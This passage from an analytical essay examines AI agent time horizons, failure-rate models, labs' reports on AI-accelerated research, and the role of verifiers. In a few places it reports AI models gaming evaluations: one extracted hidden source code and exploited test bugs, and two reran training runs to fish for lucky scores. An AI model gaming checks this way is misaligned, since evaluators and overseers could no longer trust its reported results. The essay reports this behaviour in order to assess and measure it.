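| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
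| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's current fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Cotra already thought the forecast looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half that horizon in February.

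The test set has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Across the whole set, experts supplied the time for 29% of tasks because METR had no valid measurement.

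These problems affect estimates of the time horizons more than estimates of how fast they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

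Cheating has since made some results almost impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Other models cheat too. METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert.

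Longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, solve only part of the problem. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on work with automatic scoring carries over to work without it, and we can't answer that by adding more long programming tasks.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

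p = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay, and H is the agent's half-life. Success halves with every added horizon length, so it is 50% at H, 25% at 2H and 12.5% at 3H. A task made up of many steps, any of which can ruin it, would behave this way. It is Kremer's multiplied quality with time in place of the number of steps.

The model implies that the tasks an agent can do reliably are much shorter than its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

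METR's figures don't fit a constant failure rate well. If the rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every AI model. In the table above the ratio is between 4.3 and 10.3, and in METR's 2025 paper it was about five. METR reads both horizons from the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements, and the confidence intervals are wide. But the ratio is above 3.1 for all six AI models, so success rates fall more gradually with task length than Ord's model predicts.

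Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, k:

p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k = 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In the reanalysis, k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and changed little as models improved. For people, it was about 0.37. The next table shows what the formula implies.

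| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success at 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

The value of 0.6 matches the measured 80% horizons fairly well. The last row is harder to believe, because the formula implies that a person with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only at tasks of less than half a second. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks,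 and very short ones.

The lag in reliability affects when AI can automate work. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If both double every 129 days, AI reaches 80% reliability at a given task length about 11 months after it reaches 50%. For 99% reliability, the delay would be a little over two years at Ord's original ratio and about three and a half years at k = 0.6.

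### Does the failure rate really fall during a run?

The analysis uses only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't record when a run went wrong, so it compares short tasks with long ones rather than the beginning of a run with the end. A k below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, although an agent that has understood the task and survived the first hour might be less likely to fail in the second.

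A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 25 hours on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant during any given task. Averaged over all tasks, it succeeds 50% of the time at about three and a half hours and 80% of the time at about 40 minutes. The first length is five times the second, as in METR's 2025 paper. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks.

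The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of an agent's risk of failing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 AIs to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In its estimates, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. An agent that fails at a constant rate per minute and has a half-life of 30 minutes would complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute tasks. Such a drop is hard to reconcile with nearly equal difficulty across that range.

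Nguyen and Fithian's result also implies that going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

### Many small errors or one missing skill?

Success rates alone can't show why agents fail at long tasks. One agent might have every skill it needs but make a fatal slip in 6% of the hours it works, which gives it a half-life of about 11 hours. Another might never slip, but 6% of hours call for a skill it doesn't have, such as reading a complicated diagram. Longer tasks are more likely to include such an hour, so the second agent has the same half-life and the same success curve as the first.

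Halving the rate of slips doubles the first agent's horizon but doesn't change the second's. A realistic agent has both problems. If slips ruin 5% of hours and the missing skill ruins 1%, the half-life is about 11 hours. Making slips ten times rarer raises it to 46 hours, but eliminating them raises it to only 69, because the missing skill, which caused a sixth of the failures at first, then causes all of them. A steady trend in time horizons could therefore slow down when AI needs a skill that training hasn't supplied, or jump when a new model acquires such a skill.

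More detailed data could distinguish the two explanations:

| Data | Small errors throughout | One missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at one task | Some succeed and some fail | Nearly all end the same way |
| Different tasks of equal length | Similar success rates | Some near 100%, others near zero |
| Partial credit | Scattered faults in mostly good work | One part missing or wrong, the rest good |
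| Logs of each step | The first error can come anywhere | The first error comes at the same kind of step |

Logs are the most informative of these, but they must be read carefully. An agent may misread its instructions at the start and show no sign of trouble until near the end, so analysts have to find the first serious error rather than the one that ended the run.

The two explanations also overlap. Small errors ruin a task only if the agent fails to notice and correct them, and noticing one's own errors is itself a skill. A log of Mollick's test of Claude Fable 5.2 would show many different mistakes that all went uncorrected because the AI hadn't noticed them.

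### What happens when agents try the same task again?

METR gave a GPT-5 agent, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, six attempts at each task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If errors occurred at random at a constant rate, an agent would rarely get the same result on all six attempts at a task. With that half-life, it would have a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a three-hour one. It would succeed on all six attempts for at most 7% of tasks and fail all six for at most 5%. The actual shares were several times higher, so most of the variation in success comes from which task the agent attempts rather than from luck.

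Six attempts per task can slightly exaggerate this clustering, because an agent that completes a task 90% of the time will still succeed six times in a row about half the time. The clustering shows that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for the AI, but not that one particular skill explains the hard ones, since many different weaknesses could each account for a few.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for two kinds of clustering. Related tasks, such as several versions of the same problem, can be unusually easy or hard as a group. One AI's repeated attempts at a task can also have more similar results than the task's general difficulty and the AI's general ability would predict. Nguyen and Fithian call METR's usual assumption that all attempts are independent "certainly wrong", but add that the resulting curves may still be right.

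One kind of task can determine the result for a whole range of task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, failed every task between two and four hours in METR's original test set. *How to game the METR plot* points out that this range contained only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and attributes the failures to AI companies' wariness at the time about teaching their models to hack. If that's right, the model failed because it lacked a particular skill rather than because the tasks were long. The article concludes that a company could raise its models' time horizon by training them on such contests.

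Tadepalli uses only task length to convert time horizons into the share of research that is automated, so these differences between tasks of equal length are a problem for the conversion.

Agents can complete some large programming projects, so length alone need not stop them. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an AI has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a person would need two to 17 weeks. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of 17 hours, the longest in METR's data, would have about a 4% chance of completing two weeks of work and practically no chance of completing 17.

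The failures in MirrorCode also cluster by program:

| Best result on a program | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| At least one perfect run | 17 |
| Over 99% correct, but never perfect | 4 |
| Never over 99% correct | 4 |

AI struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. The partial scores suggest that the four near-perfect programs had only small errors left, while the other four are more likely to have required something the models couldn't do. Confirming this would require examining which parts went wrong.

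MirrorCode is also unusually favorable to AI. An agent can run the original program at any time and compare its output with that of its own version, so it can find mistakes long before the end of the task. Retries and checking can make up for much unreliability, but only when mistakes can be detected, and few research projects have a finished answer to compare against.

### Can agents do whole jobs?

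Most benchmarks, including METR's, leave out much of what makes paid work difficult. Code can pass every test and still have problems that would lead a colleague to reject it. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies this stricter standard by grading AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. On the older SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade results, the best score was already close to 100%.

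An AI can score near 50% without having a serious weakness anywhere. Suppose a maintainer has four independent requirements: a change must work, break nothing else, be easy to read and fit the rest of the project. An AI that meets each requirement 84% of the time meets all four only about half the time. An AI that always meets three of them and fails the fourth half the time would get the same score. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes could show which of these is happening, but the overall score can't.

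The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at the time, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

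The evaluators also classified what was wrong with the work. A project could have more than one fault.

| Fault | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 46% |
| Incomplete work | 36% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 18% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a building that changes shape between views | 15% |

The 2.5% is more than a year old and doesn't show what AI can do now, but task length alone can't explain why it was so low. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of the time, would be expected to complete about 16% of software tasks as long as the median project, given its horizon and a k of 0.6. The difference between 16% and 2.5% presumably comes from the kind of work and the stricter standard. Many projects required an agent to work with video, drawings or three-dimensional models, and an agent that can't properly watch its own animation has little chance of noticing that the animation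 stops halfway.

The list of faults supports both explanations to some extent. A missing file is a small error that a careful check would catch, while poor quality in nearly half the projects suggests that the agents lacked some skills altogether. But the evaluators classified only the finished work, and an incomplete video might come from a forgotten instruction, a software crash or an inability to produce the remaining scenes.

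In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI agents' results on tests with their results on work inside AI companies. METR has published no horizons for many of the newest models, so Naam estimates them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on September 1, 2026, Naam's method gives almost 27 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google.

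Part of that gap may come from the method, which extends METR's scale well past 16 hours, the point at which METR stops trusting it. Companies may also give their agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth were impossible, it could not reach 80% at any task length.

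## What do the labs' own records show about where AI research is held up?

Naam's comparison uses figures from AI companies' records of their own researchers' work, some of which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2026. If weak links hold research back, the records should show large gains in code and experiments, much smaller gains in overall progress, and staff spending more of their time on whatever AI does badly. If strong capabilities make up for weak ones, the gains in overall progress should be nearly as large as the gains in code.

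A simple example makes the predictions more exact. Suppose a lab's researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. If they then divide their time as well as possible, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and the rest:

| σ | Code written | Share of time spent coding | Research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
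| 0 | 1.8 times as much | 9% | 1.8 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 24% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 18 times | 91% | 5.5 times |

Code rises faster than progress in every row except the first, so a large increase in code with a smaller increase in progress is compatible with almost any σ. How people spend their time is a better clue, because as coding gets easier they move away from it if σ is below one and toward it if σ is above one.

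### What OpenAI's agents were doing by August

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how the company's research staff use coding agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

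If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have about four times the research labor that its staff supply alone. The company doesn't claim this. The estimate counts agents' running time, so an agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

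OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of AI research in Epoch AI's taxonomy: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analyzing results, and communicating them. (Anthropic's Favaro and Wright (2026) divide research tasks much more finely, into 378 categories.) In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

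The weak-link view would predict a gap in planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how much planning agents do. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next project may take thousands of lines, so planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents made every decision.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate for such tasks that ignores these interventions therefore measures how well humans and AI perform together.

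The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The use of agents rose over the same period, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a great deal, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

OpenAI's description of research resembles an O-ring process. Researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and add it to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

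### How often do the agents succeed on their own?

OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
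| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task made a larger difference to agents' success than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That is a gap of 54 percentage points. In October, OpenAI found a gap of 11 points between tasks of three hours (46%) and six hours (35%). If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, the 46% at three hours would imply about 21% at six, well below 35%.

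Suppose a project needs one task of each type, and the agents' chances of success on each are independent. They would then complete the project unaided about 20% of the time. Succeeding at every monitoring task would raise this only to 25%, while succeeding at serving-code tasks as often as they now do at monitoring tasks would raise it to 62%.

The weak spot here is a kind of programming rather than research judgment. Forecasts in which AI automates coding before research taste treat coding as a single skill, but these figures suggest that parts of it may lag well behind the rest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% can also include tasks that agents completed with some human help.

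Better agents may not be the only reason for the rise from March to October. Researchers choose what to delegate, and EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks made up 26% of what researchers delegated in March and 72% in October, the success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the agents' improvement, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before.

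METR ran into a similar selection problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. It suggests shorter and more intense experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that participants follow the design more closely. An AI company could do this more easily than METR, for example by assigning a random sample of research tasks to agents.

Automated grading adds further uncertainty. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Work with no clear outcome, such as choosing a research direction, is probably the most likely to be left out, so the figures mainly describe work that is easy to check.

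Random grading errors would make the differences look smaller than they are. If a grader marked one in ten successes as failures and one in ten failures as successes, a reported success rate of 79% would really be 86%, and a reported 25% would be 19%. A grader that accepts plausible but faulty work would make all the rates too high.

### Are researchers moving to the work AI does badly?

Some of OpenAI's staff seem to have moved from troubleshooting, which AI had learned to do well, to other work, as a σ below one predicts. Posts per day fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting reported lower attendance, and one stopped holding them to work on other system improvements. The evidence is partly anecdotal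 and covers only one kind of work, but it shows a bottleneck disappearing within months.

A larger shift in staff effort is harder to interpret. From January to September, contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77%, the biggest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, transfers into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, EconoTimes reports. The rise therefore does not clearly show that people moved to work that needs human judgment, and safety research also includes plenty of coding. A proper test of the prediction would need data on time by type of task instead of by research area.

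Median daily spending on agents reached $2,400 per researcher in October, 62% more than in September and about four times the mid-August figure. If agents could do only a fixed set of tasks and σ were below one, their share of research spending would shrink as they became better value for money. The increase suggests that they are taking over additional tasks. But it may also reflect a switch to more expensive models or agents that write more text for the same job, so it is weak evidence about how much useful work they do.

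### Is overall progress keeping up?

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers are only a rough indication of where research is held up.

The answer about headcount implies that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, so agents add two thirds of a researcher's workday to each day a researcher works. With 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, an agent's workday is worth about a fifth of a researcher's, or less if agents have been running longer since August.

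The effect on progress is smaller still, because research also needs compute. Suppose labor and compute combine with a σ of 1, and doubling both doubles a team's output. The two answers are then consistent if compute has a weight of about 59%, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute makes up two thirds of research spending. Under these assumptions, agents raise a team's output by about 23%. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and a different σ would change the result, but the gain is far smaller than the growth in agent activity.

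Surveys can overstate the benefit of AI if respondents think about time saved instead of value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer to make by hand but isn't very important to the project. In its own survey, METR therefore asked technical workers how much more value they create with AI.

Google DeepMind reported a pattern close to the weak-link prediction. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI has begun to automate some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at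 a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

AI may have contributed even though the trend stayed steady. If each year's improvements take 25% more work to find than the last year's, AI that makes research 25% more productive keeps the pace the same. The effect may also be delayed, since OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff only in June, and research from that summer may not have reached a finished model by October.

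This may explain a later statement by Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports a November 29 interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. AI could be a major source of progress even if the total pace hasn't changed. The article also connects self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, but a lab can release models more often without improving them faster.

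Both companies had reasons to present their progress in a certain way. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that OpenAI's September figures appeared at the same time as a post by its chief scientist calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Fast acceleration strengthens the case for both. Google DeepMind's finding comes from an assessment of whether its model is dangerous, where acceleration would count against the model.

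### Signs of a compute bottleneck

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

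These statements are compatible because training a model and finding out how to train it are separate uses of chips. A lab may need thousands of experiments to discover an algorithm that greatly reduces the compute needed for the final training run. Kaplan's account supports the idea that capabilities can rise quickly without ever larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion requires. It isn't evidence that AI researchers could find the algorithms without a large supply of compute for experiments.

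Events at OpenAI in August provide some evidence that a shortage of chips was holding up experiments. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The amount used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

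Researchers therefore had other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if compute was scarcer than ideas. But even mediocre ideas would have been worth testing on chips that would otherwise have sat idle. A better test would compare the results of the replacement experiments with the results of the experiments that OpenAI postponed.

### What is visible from outside the labs?

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research on public software data by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. Anyone who measures research progress by lines of code will therefore greatly overestimate it. The finding doesn't show that σ is low, however, since code also rises faster than output at a σ of 1 or 2.

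In August, METR looked for faster progress in public records of discoveries, where it can compare years before and after AI became useful. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. It found the clearest acceleration in software vulnerabilities:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June |
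| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |

Most of the additional reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI, but few of those for Firefox and Microsoft do. The total number of reported vulnerabilities was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited was only 10% higher. Attackers may need time to catch up with the new discoveries.

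METR found that mathematics has probably accelerated too, but by less. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR considers the solutions weak evidence of acceleration, and the number of preprints doesn't show how valuable the preprints are.

The third area, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to AI research. METR tracked seven measures and found no clear acceleration in any. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no recent change in pace. In a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, AI set the latest acknowledged record by cutting the time about 23%, but earlier contestants made improvements of similar size. In the nanoGPT speedrun, five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of overall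 progress.

METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle. In most of these contests, a computer can measure an improvement easily and precisely. AI usually does best under those conditions, so a lack of reliable checks is unlikely to be the weak link. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities than on speeding up public benchmarks. Or AI may have quickly used up the improvements within its reach, as in the apple-picking model.

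Secrecy could also explain the result. AI companies have little reason to publish a better training method, and public contestants may not have had access to the same AI capabilities as the companies. Anthropic limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development, including work on training systems.

The companies have disclosed a few internal discoveries. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which AI proposes and tests new algorithms, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this piece took up about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

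## By what means can strong capabilities make up for weak ones?

As the AlphaEvolve figures suggest, a lab gains little from making one part of its work ever faster. It may gain more by using AI's strengths to get around its weaknesses. AI can attempt a difficult step many times, divide it into easier parts or use a tool. The lab can also give the step to a person, change the work so that the step isn't needed, or train AI in the missing skill. Most of these methods need a verifier, a reliable way to check whether work is correct.

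### Trying again

Suppose a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right half the time. It completes all 20 in about one run in a million. If a verifier checks every step and the AI gets up to five attempts at each, its chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and its chance of completing the project is 53%. With up to ten attempts per step, the project's chance of completion rises to 98%. The AI still gets each attempt right only half the time, and it needs only about two attempts per step on average.

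Frequent checks greatly reduce the work needed to get one correct run. The table shows the average amount of work if AI repeats each stretch of steps until that stretch passes the check at its end.

| Steps between checks | Steps attempted | Checks made |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 million | 1 million |
| 10 | 20,480 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 640 | 128 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

If the only check comes at the end and the work fails it, the AI can't identify which step went wrong and has to redo all of them. Fewer checks were often better in the task-chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, but in that model a person did the checking and human time was the main cost.

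These figures assume that attempts are independent, but METR's GPT-5 agent often failed a task on every attempt. If each of the 20 steps has a 5% chance of requiring a skill the AI lacks, the AI will complete the project at most 36% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

### What a faulty verifier costs

The calculation also assumes a perfect verifier. The next table shows how often AI completes the project correctly when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong work.

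| Wrong attempts that the verifier accepts | Up to five attempts per step | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 82% |
| 5% | 23% | 38% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

More attempts can't fix this problem, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer to get through. Rejecting correct work does less damage, because more attempts can make up for it, though they take more time. If a verifier never accepts wrong work but rejects half of all correct work, the success rate with five attempts falls to 0.4%, but 12 attempts per step bring it back to 53%.

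The weaker an AI is at a step, the more accurate the verifier must be. If the AI gets the step right only 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, about half of the accepted attempts are wrong.

AI research often uses scores that vary by chance, and an AI model can exploit this by trying repeatedly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one from a paper they had never seen. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score from 20 runs of a useless method is about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true average.

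After adjusting for such reruns and for slower training, Owen and Bye found that the better of the two models had achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. New runs of the winning method would show whether its score was due to luck, but they use more compute and only happen if someone requires them.

### Why quantity counts in mathematics

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a mathematician or an AI writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a program checks that every step follows. The program almost never accepts a false proof, so failed attempts waste only computing power and one success is enough. A long proof also divides into smaller results that the program can check separately.

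OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows the scale this can reach. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that they sometimes do. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That output would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours, about a fifth of the search time, putting the proof into Lean and verifying it.

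The 10,000 agents exchanged messages, so their attempts were not independent. People also chose the problem, so the result is much better evidence that AI can solve a well-chosen problem than that it can choose one. OpenAI began after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumor about this one concerned Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI's help. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

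In October, OpenAI spread its effort over many problems instead. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups of results. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000 including failures.

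The model produced results on about 9% of the problems. Without a good verifier, such a low success rate would be of little use. If the model had written 372 correct papers and 3,628 wrong ones, and referees had accepted one in ten of the wrong ones, the collection would contain 363 wrong papers, almost as many as correct ones.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

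A proof checker also verifies only the statement it receives. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena post's finding that in around 38 of 290 cases, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the central theorem of OpenAI's December work on four-dimensional spheres, but the six papers contain broader results. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

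### Smaller parts and better tools

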